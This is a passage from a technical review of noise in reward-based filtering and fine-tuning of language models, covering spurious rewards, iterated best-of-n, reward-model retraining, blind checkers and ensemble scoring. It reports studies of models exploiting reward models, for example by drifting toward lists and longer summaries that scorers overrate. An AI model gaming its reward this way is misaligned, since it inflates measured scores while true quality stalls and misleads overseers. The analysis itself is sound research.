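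Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. The paper compares two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after training on more focused data began. In each comparison, both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the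 later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later version gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same within each comparison, the difference must come from the models.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score of one version of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no real problems to practice on, so the gain probably came from strengthening its response to the instruction and answer format. But 68.5% was the best result of 32 runs, and a typical run gained much less.

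### Where unselected training gained nothing

Random rewards often did not improve other models. Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo-2 models stayed about the same or got worse. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, early versions of OLMo-2 barely improved even with correct rewards, apparently because they lacked the ability that later versions had but rarely used.

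Changing the task or the algorithm could also remove the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on freshly generated calculations only when the rewards were correct. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics problems with random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that don't use clipping. Under GRPO, it rose with one random seed and fell with another.

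Fine-tuning on unfiltered answers can also make a model worse. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3-4B write solutions and then judge its own work. Training on all the programs it wrote, without filtering, made it worse than the starting model on two sets of coding problems. Training on only the programs that passed its own checks raised accuracy by up to 4.2 and 6.7 points. Selection therefore contributed more than the whole reported gain here, because it also offset the loss from unfiltered training.

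This conflicts with the improvement that Zhang and colleagues found in other Qwen3 models. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues chose settings for each model and adjusted them for the final test. That could explain the different results, but neither study tested it.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports another large gain from selection. Qwen2.5-7B revised its own attempts at Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Accuracy was 52.9% after training on 6,500 unfiltered revisions and 63.0% after training on 5,900 filtered ones. The filtered set was slightly smaller, so the number of examples can't explain the 10-point gain.

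The lenient filters tested by Zhou and colleagues also produced almost no gain. In their experiment with game projects, adding duplicates of the reference projects made the model worse, so extra training steps alone did not cause the improvement with a strict filter.

A developer therefore can't assume that the gain measured without selection on one model or task will be the same on another. *Spurious Rewards* recommends including such baselines as controls and testing across model families.

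### Selecting prompts instead of answers

A pass-or-fail filter drops every prompt that has no accepted answer, so it selects prompts as well as answers. The choice of prompts can affect training even if the scorer never ranks two answers to the same prompt correctly.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a large effect of this kind in reinforcement learning. They compared GRPO with Reinforce, a simpler method that gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, Reinforce makes them all less likely without indicating what would be better. Such a prompt has no effect in GRPO.

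The table shows average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. The last method is Reinforce trained without the prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Repeated rejection sampling | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce without uniform prompts | 56.4% | 28.5% |

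Dropping those prompts was enough to match GRPO. In separate tests on the Llama model, dropping prompts with only wrong answers produced most of the improvement in training reward, while dropping those with only correct answers did little.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring the prompts that the model always fails. But subtracting the average reward in Reinforce also cancels the effect of those prompts, and it didn't improve the training reward. The table is good evidence that dropping prompts helps Reinforce, but weaker evidence that this is why GRPO works.

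A random arm that uses only the prompts left after filtering removes this effect from the gain. To measure it, a developer needs another arm with the same number of random answers to prompts drawn from the original set. The total then has three parts:

total gain = unselected gain + gain from prompts + gain from answers

The rule R = ρ²S, with ρ measured within prompts, applies only to the last part.

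*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared prompt selection with a random control. A critic, a model that predicts the chance of success, chose which prompts Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct would train on. Over 12 random seeds, final accuracy was 0.9 points higher than with ordinary training. When the same procedure chose prompts at random, final accuracy was 0.1 points lower than with ordinary training, so the whole gain came from the critic's choices. The random version also trained on more groups in which every answer was wrong. The critic's advantage was larger early in training, at 3 points, so choosing prompts mostly made the model learn faster.

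## What happens when filtering and training are repeated?

Repeating filtering and training usually raises quality further, but when a reward model does the scoring, each round tends to add less than the one before. If the reward model makes the same errors every round, noise accounts for the same share of each round's score gain. If the errors change between rounds, quality rises more, but noise accounts for a growing share of the score gain because the answers differ less and less in quality. Retraining the reward model between rounds helps, although the improvement flattened after about three rounds in the main experiment that tested this.

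### A fixed scorer

Suppose training is perfect, so that one draw from the trained model is equivalent to a best-of-n pick from the old one. Suppose also that the scorer always gives the same text the same score. Then k rounds of best-of-n have exactly the same effect as one round of best-of-n^k.

Three rounds of best-of-16 filtering and training select as strictly as one round of best-of-4,096, but take 48 draws per prompt instead of 4,096. Let u be a score rank among the original model's answers, from 0 to 1. The best of 16 answers ranks below u only if all 16 do, which has probability u^16. After training, the new model's answers follow this distribution, so the best of 16 new answers ranks below u with probability (u^16)^16 = u^256. A third round gives u^4096.

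In the running example, with ρ = 0.7 and n = 16, one round raised quality by 1.24. Two rounds are equivalent to best-of-256, which has a selection intensity of 2.83, and three are equivalent to best-of-4096, which has 3.63. The total gain is therefore 1.98 after two rounds and 2.54 after three. Training changes how often each score occurs, but answers with a given score are as good as before. The slope b that links quality to score is therefore still 0.49, and noise still makes up 51% of the score gain.

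Reliability does fall, with ρ² only 0.22 among the trained model's answers, because quality and error are no longer independent. A mediocre answer can be in this group only if the scorer overrated it. A developer who measured ρ at this point and used 1 − ρ² would put the noise share at 78% instead of 51%, so b is the number to measure after the first round.

The noise share stays constant under the assumption that errors are normally distributed and independent at the start. With real reward models, repeated rounds can quickly add up to filtering so strict that quality falls. The table shows the curve from Gao and colleagues applied to the earlier example, in which gold gain peaks at best-of-64.

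| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent single round | Fraction of the peak gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-16 | 94% |
| 2 | best-of-256 | 96% |
| 3 | best-of-4,096 | 73% |
| 4 | best-of-65,536 | 39% |
| 5 | best-of-1,048,576 | −3% |

The first round would give nearly all the available gain, but after five rounds the model would be slightly worse than at the start. Imperfect training would slow this down.

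### Errors that change between rounds

Now suppose the scorer's errors are independent in each round, as one-off errors would be.

The second round then has the advantage of new information, but it has less to select from. In the first round, 49% of the variance in quality was predictable from the score and 51% was not. The winners of best-of-16 have much more similar scores than ordinary answers, with only 29.5% of the original variance. Selection shrinks the predictable part of quality by the same factor and leaves the rest alone, so the variance of quality falls from 1 to

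0.49 × 0.295 + 0.51 = 0.655

The error variance stays at 1.041 and the variance of quality in the second round is 0.655, so reliability is 0.655 / (0.655 + 1.041) = 0.39. The formula R = iρσ_q then gives a gain of 0.89. In the third round, the variance of quality falls to 0.476, reliability to 0.31, and the gain to 0.68. The table compares the two cases.

| Round | Total quality gain, same errors | Noise share of the round, same errors | Total quality gain, new errors | Noise share of the round, new errors |
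|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 51% | 1.24 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.98 | 51% | 2.12 | 61% |
| 3 | 2.54 | 51% | 2.81 | 69% |

The figures for new errors are based on the assumption that quality stays normally distributed after each round, which is only roughly true. Filtering with a perfect scorer would have produced a gain of 3.63 over the same three rounds.

Breeders call this loss of variance the Bulmer effect. In plants and animals, some of the variance is restored each generation because each offspring receives a random half of each parent's genes. A language model that learned the distribution of kept answers exactly would have no such source of variety, so its answers would become more alike in every round.

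Real scorers make both kinds of error. If half the error variance is systematic, as in the earlier example, the model inherits about half a point of systematic error for every point of quality it gains. This ratio is the same in every round, so repetition increases the total inherited error but not its share of the gain.

A developer can get some idea of which case applies by scoring the trained model's unfiltered answers with the original reward model. After three rounds, their mean score would have risen by 5.18 if the errors were all fixed, but by only 2.81, the same as the gain in quality, if they were all new.

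### Pass-or-fail filters

The difference between fixed and changing errors is larger still for a pass-or-fail filter. A model that learned the accepted answers exactly would always pass a fixed checker, so the second round would keep every answer and change nothing, however many were wrong. With the earlier filter, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the share of correct answers on a problem would rise from 2% to 8% in the first round and stay there.

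If the checker's errors were new each round, every round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 4.5. Accuracy on the same problem would rise from 2% to 8%, then 29%, then 65%. The gains grow at first because the variance of a right-or-wrong quality is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and this rises until half the answers are correct and then falls.

Neither case matches real training closely. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their filter for game projects, the rate of clean launches rose more in the second round than in the first, even though the test stayed the same. Exact learning would have produced a rate of 100% after one round, but the actual rate was 13.6%. In a real round of training, the model learns only part of what the filter selected, so later rounds can still improve it.

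### Retraining the reward model

Gao and colleagues worked out what reinforcement learning should gain if developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons between rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2. Their curve for the gold gain in reinforcement learning is

d(α − β log d)

with d = √KL. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k with a freshly trained reward model. The gains then add up to

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

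With k rounds, the gold score is βd log k higher than with one long round, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. This gain comes entirely from the β term, which causes the later decline. The α term, which contains the loss from selecting on noise, doesn't depend on k. On this account, retraining the reward model keeps it accurate on the new model's answers but doesn't make it less noisy.

Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay constant from round to round and that the distances add up. They expected the formula to fail when the individual rounds become very short, and left the assumptions for others to test. The loss of variance is a reason to doubt that α and β stay constant. For best-of-n, the initial slope of the gold gain is proportional to ρσ_q, which falls from 0.70 to 0.50 to 0.39 over the three rounds with new errors. The distances don't add up for repeated best-of-n with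 a fixed scorer, where three rounds of best-of-16 give a d of 2.71, which is twice the first round's 1.35 rather than three times. They may come closer to adding up in reinforcement learning, since Gao and colleagues based that assumption on how KL divergence grew in their training runs.

The most direct test is Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer compared pairs of the current model's answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the results. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

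The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, and the best gold score rose. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a small gap remained after the fourth. The gold score became negative in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but in the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL divergence if each round had restarted from the original model.

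Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. To test whether this was because old comparisons remain useful or because the pooled set is larger, Wolf and colleagues drew a sample from all rounds that was no larger than the newest set. It did only slightly better than the newest set alone, so most of the advantage came from the amount of data. A single round supplied only half of the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Because more data makes a reward model more reliable, α probably rose between rounds instead of staying constant.

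The starting point of each round also mattered. When training continued from the previous round's model, that model had already learned to exploit its reward model, and training with the new reward model didn't undo this. The average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, meaning that the model's answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them. Restarting from the original model avoided the problem, but it kept only the comparisons from earlier rounds and discarded what the language model had learned.

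Averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the newest reward model. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging scores worked almost as well as pooling the data. All these models are tiny by current standards, and reinforcement learning moved them tens or hundreds of nats from where they started, compared with less than 2 for one round of best-of-16. The result is therefore more useful for judging which choices matter than for estimating how many rounds a large model can use.

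Breeders face a similar problem with genomic selection, in which they choose parents using a prediction from DNA markers instead of waiting to measure the grown plant or animal. They fit the prediction to a population with both marker data and field measurements. Over later generations, the reshuffling of genes weakens the association between the markers and the genes that affect the trait, and selection reduces the genetic differences the markers could predict. Accuracy falls until breeders refit the prediction with measurements from the newer, selected generations, just as Wolf and colleagues needed comparisons of the latest model's answers.

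### Where repeated curation leads

Several papers have studied the limit of many rounds mathematically. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people see K outputs and pick one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The paper also assumes that the next model learns the distribution of picked outputs exactly.

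When K is very large, one round changes the probability of an output x from p(x) to

p(x) × w(x) / E[w], where w = e^r

The average of w in the next round is therefore E[w²]/E[w], which equals

E[w] + Var(w)/E[w]

This is the selection term of the Price equation with w as the trait. The expected reward grows in proportion to the variance of the reward and stops growing when all outputs are equally rewarded. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K ≥ 2, E[w] rises by at least ((K − 1)/K) · Var(w)/w_max, where w_max is the highest possible value of w. Over many rounds, the expected reward approaches its maximum and the variance of the reward approaches zero.

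They also show that, for large K, t rounds of this process give the same model as maximizing reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Each additional round therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Repeated filtering optimizes the reward even though the fine-tuning step never uses the rewards.

The variance vanishes only because the reward has a maximum. If scores were normally distributed, they would have no maximum, and each round of this kind would raise the average score by σ_r² and average quality by σ_q² (2.04 and 1 in the running example). The variance and the 51% noise share would stay the same.

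The theorem's conclusion is about r, the reward that people or a reward model act on. If r contains a fixed error, the model converges on the answers with the highest scores, including any that score highly only because of the error. Ferbach and colleagues ran an experiment that illustrates the problem with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They repeatedly generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 according to how confident a classifier was about their class, and retrained the image generator. The reward didn't explicitly favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal over ten rounds. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the reward still rose before leveling off.

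### More than one reward

Selecting with several different rewards can prevent the collapse onto a single kind of answer. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) changes the setup so that each pick uses one of two rewards, chosen at random. If the two rewards favor clearly different outputs, the trained model keeps producing both kinds, in proportions close to how often each reward was used, and the variance of each reward stays above zero. If the favored outputs are too similar, the trained model settles on a compromise and the variance drops.

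In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the entropy of the generated images across the ten classes was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two and 1.69 with five. Perfectly even coverage would give 2.30. The images also became more similar to real ones. Each reward favored a different class, so adding rewards covered more of the real data almost by design.

Variety of this kind doesn't necessarily help with noise. Suppose two scorers try to measure the same quality but make different errors. Both correctly give a good answer a 2. A mediocre answer deserves a 0, but the first scorer gives it a 3 and the second gives it a 0. If the scorers take turns and their normalizing constants are equal, the good answer's weight is e² = 7.4 and the mediocre one's is (e³ + 1)/2 = 10.5. If the developer instead averages the scores before computing the weights, the good answer's weight is still 7.4, but the mediocre one's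 is only e^1.5 = 4.5. Taking turns gives more weight than averaging does to answers that only one scorer rates very highly. The method of Falahati and colleagues therefore suits rewards that reflect real differences in taste, but it would be a poor way to correct scoring errors.

### Does noise with a mean of zero matter?

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) state in *Spend Wisely* that their results on repeated filtering also hold for noisy rewards. Their filter keeps each answer with a probability equal to its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. For this filter, zero-mean noise cancels out if it is drawn anew for each decision. If an answer deserves 0.6 and the scorer gives it 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability, the filter still keeps it 60% of the time. The kept answers have the same distribution as they would without noise, so the trained model is the same.

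The argument doesn't apply to best-of-n, where noise changes which answer is selected. In the running example, errors that average zero remove 30% of the attainable gain in the first round. Even with Yang and colleagues' filter, errors don't cancel near the ends of the scale. If a worthless answer's score is off by +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, the filter keeps it 20% of the time in the first case and never in the second, which averages to 10%.

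This robustness comes with weak selection. The filter's gain per round is the reward's variance divided by its mean. If rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the gain is 0.08, or 0.4 standard deviations. Best-of-16 with ρ = 0.7 gains 1.24 standard deviations despite its noise.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, examined the question for the Bradley-Terry type of selection. They added noise ε to the reward each time a person judges an output, to represent differing tastes and inconsistent choices. If the noise has the same distribution for every output, the final model is the same as without it. For large K, selection depends on

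Q(x) = e^(r(x)) × E[e^ε]

and the second factor is then the same for every output.

Noise with a mean of zero can still favor some outputs if it varies more for them than for others. For normal noise with standard deviation s, the second factor is e^(s²/2), which has the same effect as adding s²/2 points to the output's reward. That is 0.125 points when s is 0.5 and 4.5 points when s is 3. Repeated rounds would strengthen this preference for inconsistently judged answers until the model wrote little else, even if people's errors about each answer averaged to zero.

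An ordinary reward model makes the same errors every time it scores a text, and none of this covers them. Zhao and colleagues treat such fixed errors separately and find that even a tiny one can make the process converge on an entirely different set of outputs. This happens when some outputs are almost as good as the best ones and the error is large enough to reverse their order.

Small fixed errors in the scores can decide which answers a model ends up with, but they can't make those answers much worse. If no score is wrong by more than η, the top-scoring answer is at most 2η worse than the best one, because the scorer can overrate the first by at most η and underrate the second by at most η. Large errors on unusual answers are the danger, because many rounds of selection will eventually turn up those answers if the model can produce them.

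Mixing in data from a fixed reference source limits the effect. Zhao and colleagues prove that the process is stable against small errors if the reference data make up more than (K − 1)/K of each training set. This threshold is 75% for K = 4 and 94% for K = 16, which would leave little room for the filtered answers. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Zhao and colleagues need much less reference data in a model with very large K. The image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues was also stable with two thirds reference data.

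### Noise from small training sets

The main result of *Spend Wisely* concerns another source of noise, the limited number of answers in each training set. The mathematical results above assume unlimited samples. With finite samples, each round of training adds random error to the model.

Later rounds partly correct errors from earlier ones, but errors from the last round remain. Yang and colleagues prove, in a simplified case where the model learns a single number, that the best way to spend a fixed budget is to grow the training set by a constant factor each round. More generally, they show that if the training set stays the same size, the model has at least a one-in-four chance of remaining a fixed distance from the best possible reward, however many rounds it trains.

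The test used Llama-3-8B and grade-school mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. The filter kept solutions with the right final answer without checking the reasoning, much like the filter in STaR, a self-training method from 2022.

| Training set | Standard | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Same size each round (best of three sizes) | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
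| Doubling each round | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

Doubling the training set helped at every level, and most at the middle one. So if a later round also uses more data, a developer can't attribute all of its gain to another round of selection.

### Errors the checker cannot see

A loop may also remove only the errors its checker can detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a system in which a cheap model answers each question and a second model checks the answer. When the checker rejects an answer, a stronger model supplies a replacement, and the cheap model trains on these replacements. The cheap model therefore gets no corrections for wrong answers that the checker accepts.

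In a test with mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B. In every round, the checker's estimate was that about 3% of the answers that reached the user were wrong, but comparison with the true solutions put the figure between 14% and 32%. The training made Qwen2.5-7B worse, and the checker's estimate did not show the decline.

This result comes from one training run, and the decline probably had little to do with the checker's mistakes. Rajput and colleagues think that training only on the hardest questions, with answers in another model's style, damaged the cheap model's output format. But the gap between 3% and the true error rate existed before any training, and it is good evidence that a developer can't track a loop's progress using the same checker that runs the loop.

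They also found that the same checker's false positive rate f was 12% on answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% on answers from one with 14 billion, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. If f also rises as a single model improves over several rounds, the filter will gradually stop working. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers. Filtering would raise accuracy by 17 points if f were still 12%, but by only 7 points if it had risen to 55%. The comparison was between separate models, so it doesn't prove that f rises during training.

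A stronger checker largely solved the problem on harder mathematics questions, where 39% of the cheap model's answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 accepted about 5% of the wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. It also rejected 46% of all answers, including some correct ones. Rajput and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because every rejected answer means paying for another. It would matter much less when filtering training data, since losing some correct answers does little harm if enough remain. About 96% of the answers GPT-4.1 accepted were correct, compared with at most 79% for GPT-4o-mini.

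Rajput and colleagues simulated a working loop because the real one failed. The task was to sort inputs into ten classes, and the checker accepted every answer in a region covering 70% of the inputs. The table shows the student model's own error rate after eight rounds, averaged over 20 runs.

| Training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.8% |
| Corrections of rejected answers, plus the student's accepted answers | 35.6% |
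| Corrections of rejected answers only | 30.4% |
| Corrections of rejected answers only, with a perfect checker | 28.3% |
| Correct answers for every input | 24.8% |

The second row is closest to rejection-sampling fine-tuning because the student trains on its own accepted answers. Training reduced its error rate by 8.2 points, but training on correct answers for every input would have reduced it by 19.0 points. Adding the accepted answers made the result 5.2 points worse than training on the corrections alone, because many of the accepted answers were wrong and the student learned to repeat them.

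The student still improved somewhat on inputs where the checker accepted everything. Training reduced the share of wrong answers among those that reached the user from 33.4% to 24.9%. This share would have stayed about the same if corrections had helped only on the kinds of input where the checker worked, so what the student learned from errors the checker could detect evidently carried over to some it could not. The checker's own estimate of the error rate stayed between 4% and 5% throughout, with or without training, so it reflected neither the improvement nor the remaining errors.

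## How can the noise share be measured and reduced?

A developer can measure the noise share by having an independent scorer rate the kept answers and some randomly chosen ones. If the gap between the two groups is half as large as it was under the first scorer, about half of the original score gain was noise. Ratings for 300 prompts give an estimate accurate to within about nine percentage points. Averaging several scorers' ratings reduces only the noise they don't share. Selecting less strictly helps mainly when a scorer is unreliable on the answers it rates highest.

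### Rescoring the kept answers

Suppose scorer A runs a best-of-n filter. The measurement takes four steps:

1. Draw n answers to each prompt and keep the one that A scores highest.
2. Pick another of the n answers at random.
3. Have scorer B rate both answers without knowing which one A chose. B can be a group of people or a model that played no part in the selection.
4. Divide B's gain (its mean rating of the kept answers minus its mean rating of the random ones) by A's gain.

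The result is the realized reliability. It corresponds to what breeders call realized heritability. The noise share is 1 minus the realized reliability.

To see why this works, write the two scores as r_A = q + e_A and r_B = q + e_B, and let Δ stand for the difference in means between kept and random answers. Then

S_A = Δq + Δe_A and S_B = Δq + Δe_B

The filter selects answers with high r_A, so it raises e_A as well as quality. If B's errors are independent of both quality and A's errors, the filter doesn't affect them, so Δe_B averages zero. B's gain is then the realized gain, and S_B/S_A = R/S. This holds even if the distributions aren't normal or the relationship between score and quality isn't linear.

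B doesn't have to be more accurate than A. Random errors in B's ratings make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. They would lower the correlation between A and B, which is one reason to measure the gain rather than the correlation.

### An example with 300 prompts

In this invented example, a judge model and human raters use the same 100-point scale, and the filter is best-of-16.

| | Kept answers | Random answers | Gain |
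|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model (A) | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Human raters (B) | 59 | 47 | 12 |

The realized reliability is 12/25 = 0.48, so the noise share is 52%. The raters are 3 points stricter than the judge on random answers. Without the random answers, a developer would have counted those 3 points as noise.

Suppose quality and the raters' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points among answers to the same prompt. The difference between the ratings of a kept and a random answer then has a standard deviation of about 19 points. With 300 prompts and one rating per answer, the standard error of the raters' gain is 19/√300 = 1.1 points. The 95% interval for that gain is 9.8 to 14.2 points, which puts the noise share between 43% and 61%. With 75 prompts, the noise share would be between 35% and 69%. The judge can easily score thousands of prompts, so sampling error in its gain has little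 effect.

Covering more prompts is better than rating each answer several times. Using the same 600 ratings to rate each answer three times would cover only 100 prompts and raise the standard error from 1.1 to 1.5 points.

### Shared errors and mismatched units

The estimate is too favorable if A and B make some of the same mistakes. Let s be the error they share, so that e_A = s + a and e_B = s + b. By favoring answers that A overrates, the filter also raises s, and B's gain becomes R + Δs. With normal distributions, the measured ratio is

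S_B/S_A = ρ² + σ_s²/σ_A²

where σ_A² is the variance of A's scores. In the running example, ρ² is 0.49. If B shares half of A's error variance, the ratio comes out at 0.745, and the noise share appears to be 26% instead of 51%. A developer should therefore read a noise share measured with a similar model as a minimum.

The two scores must also be in the same units, so that one extra point of true quality raises both by one point on average. If B shrinks its ratings toward the mean, A looks noisier than it is. Dividing each gain by its own standard deviation doesn't fix this, because the ratio then becomes ρ_A × ρ_B. If ρ_A is 0.7 and ρ_B is 0.9, that gives 0.63 instead of 0.49.

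A third scorer, C, can remove the dependence on units. If all three have independent errors and c is the correlation between two of them among answers to the same prompt, then

ρ_A² = c_AB × c_AC / c_BC

With ρ_C = 0.8, this gives 0.63 × 0.56 / 0.72 = 0.49. A developer who only wants to know how much quality rose can skip the conversion and report B's gain in B's units.

### Two-scorer measurements on real reward models

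Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) published data that allow this calculation in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They trained all 25 on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. One reward model picked the best of n summaries, and the others rescored the winner. The table gives the gains over an unselected summary for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

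| n | Selecting model | Others from the same pretrained copy | Others from different copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 (90%) | 0.49 (76%) |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 (89%) | 1.35 (76%) |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

The percentages barely change with n, as the straight-line rule predicts. The noise share appears to be 11% when the second scorer comes from the same pretrained copy and 24% when it comes from a different one, so a scorer from the same copy misses more than half of the noise that a scorer from a different copy detects. The 24% still counts only errors that depend on the random seed, and leaves out any bias in the comparisons, which affects all 25 reward models.

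Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of such a bias when they trained models by reinforcement learning. They judged the answers with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons and with PaLM 2, which had not seen them. PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases where further training made the answers worse. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their comparisons, one to guide training and one to measure it. The two scores diverged as training went on, but both reward models started from the same pretraining, so the gap probably understated the noise.

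A developer can also estimate the gain before selecting anything. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider the ideal result of reinforcement learning against scorer A with a KL penalty of weight λ. They show that the gain according to B is

Cov(r_B, w) / E[w], where w = e^(r_A/λ)

This is the selection term of the Price equation, calculated over the starting model's ordinary answers, so both scorers only need to rate a sample of those answers. The sample must be large when λ is small, because a few high-scoring answers then carry almost all the weight.

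Measuring the noise doesn't improve the selection. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares ways to correct for the winner's curse in experiments that test several treatments and adopt the best performer.

In their simulations, the uncorrected results worked best for choosing a treatment. For estimating the winner's value when treatments were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which picks the winner with one half of the data, measures it with the other half, then swaps the halves. A developer with several human ratings per answer could split the ratings the same way and wouldn't need a separate scorer B. Cross-fitting would work less well with repeated runs of one judge model, because the judge's stable errors appear in both halves.

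### Averaging several scorers

Averaging k scorers with independent errors divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²/k) = kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

Psychologists call this the Spearman-Brown formula and use it to predict how much lengthening a test improves its reliability. Averaging doesn't reduce error that the scorers share. The table starts from the reliability of 0.49 in the running example.

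| Number of scorers | Reliability, independent errors | Reliability, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Using four scorers with independent errors cuts the noise share from 51% to 21% and raises the realized best-of-16 gain from 1.24 to 1.57. If the scorers share half their error variance, the noise share falls only to 39% and the gain rises only to 1.37. Two scorers with independent errors do at least as well as any number of scorers that share half their error variance.

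A developer can measure the realized reliability of the average to find out which column is closer. With 300 prompts, the difference between 0.79 and 0.61 is about three standard errors.

### Experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first study of averaged reward models for language model training, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. At n = 12,500, the five together produced a gold score up to about 30% higher than a single reward model. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. Part of that improvement came from avoiding the decline in quality that a single reward model causes at such a large n.

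With the wrong labels, quality still fell at high n when the five reward models' scores were simply averaged. It did not fall under two more cautious rules, one that used the lowest of the five scores and one that subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. Going from three to four reward models helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate the problem for best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, and their best-of-64 results on Reddit summaries show how much it matters how the ensemble is built. The table gives the share of prompts on which the larger T5 reward model scored the selected summary higher than an unselected one.

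| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five from the same pretrained copy | 87.3% |
| Average of five from different pretrained copies | 90.0% |

Even the more varied ensemble passed on shared errors to models trained with reinforcement learning. About 8% of the answers in the chat training data contained lists, compared with roughly half of the answers from a model trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. All five reward models favored these features, so averaging their scores couldn't remove the preference.

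The choice of labels may explain the different conclusions. In the first study, the labels came from the gold scorer, so any bias in them counted as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used human choices, which can contain biases that a reward model learns and an independent judge doesn't share.

Newer theory supports the less optimistic view. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training with a large ensemble of reward models matches training on true quality if the models' errors average out to zero, but that adding more models does not remove errors they share.

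When scorers differ in kind, a learned combination can do better than an average. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) fit one to a small set of true ratings, using either a weighted sum or a small neural network. The network can lower an answer's combined score when one scorer's rating becomes suspiciously high, which an average can't do. They prove that the mean squared error of any combination is at least the variance in quality that the scorers leave unexplained. In the last row of the reliability table, this minimum is 34% of the variance in quality when the scorers share half their error variance, and only a scorer with new information could reduce it.

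### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks answer i with probability proportional to e^(βr_i), so it doesn't always keep the top one. When β is zero, every answer has the same chance, and as β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

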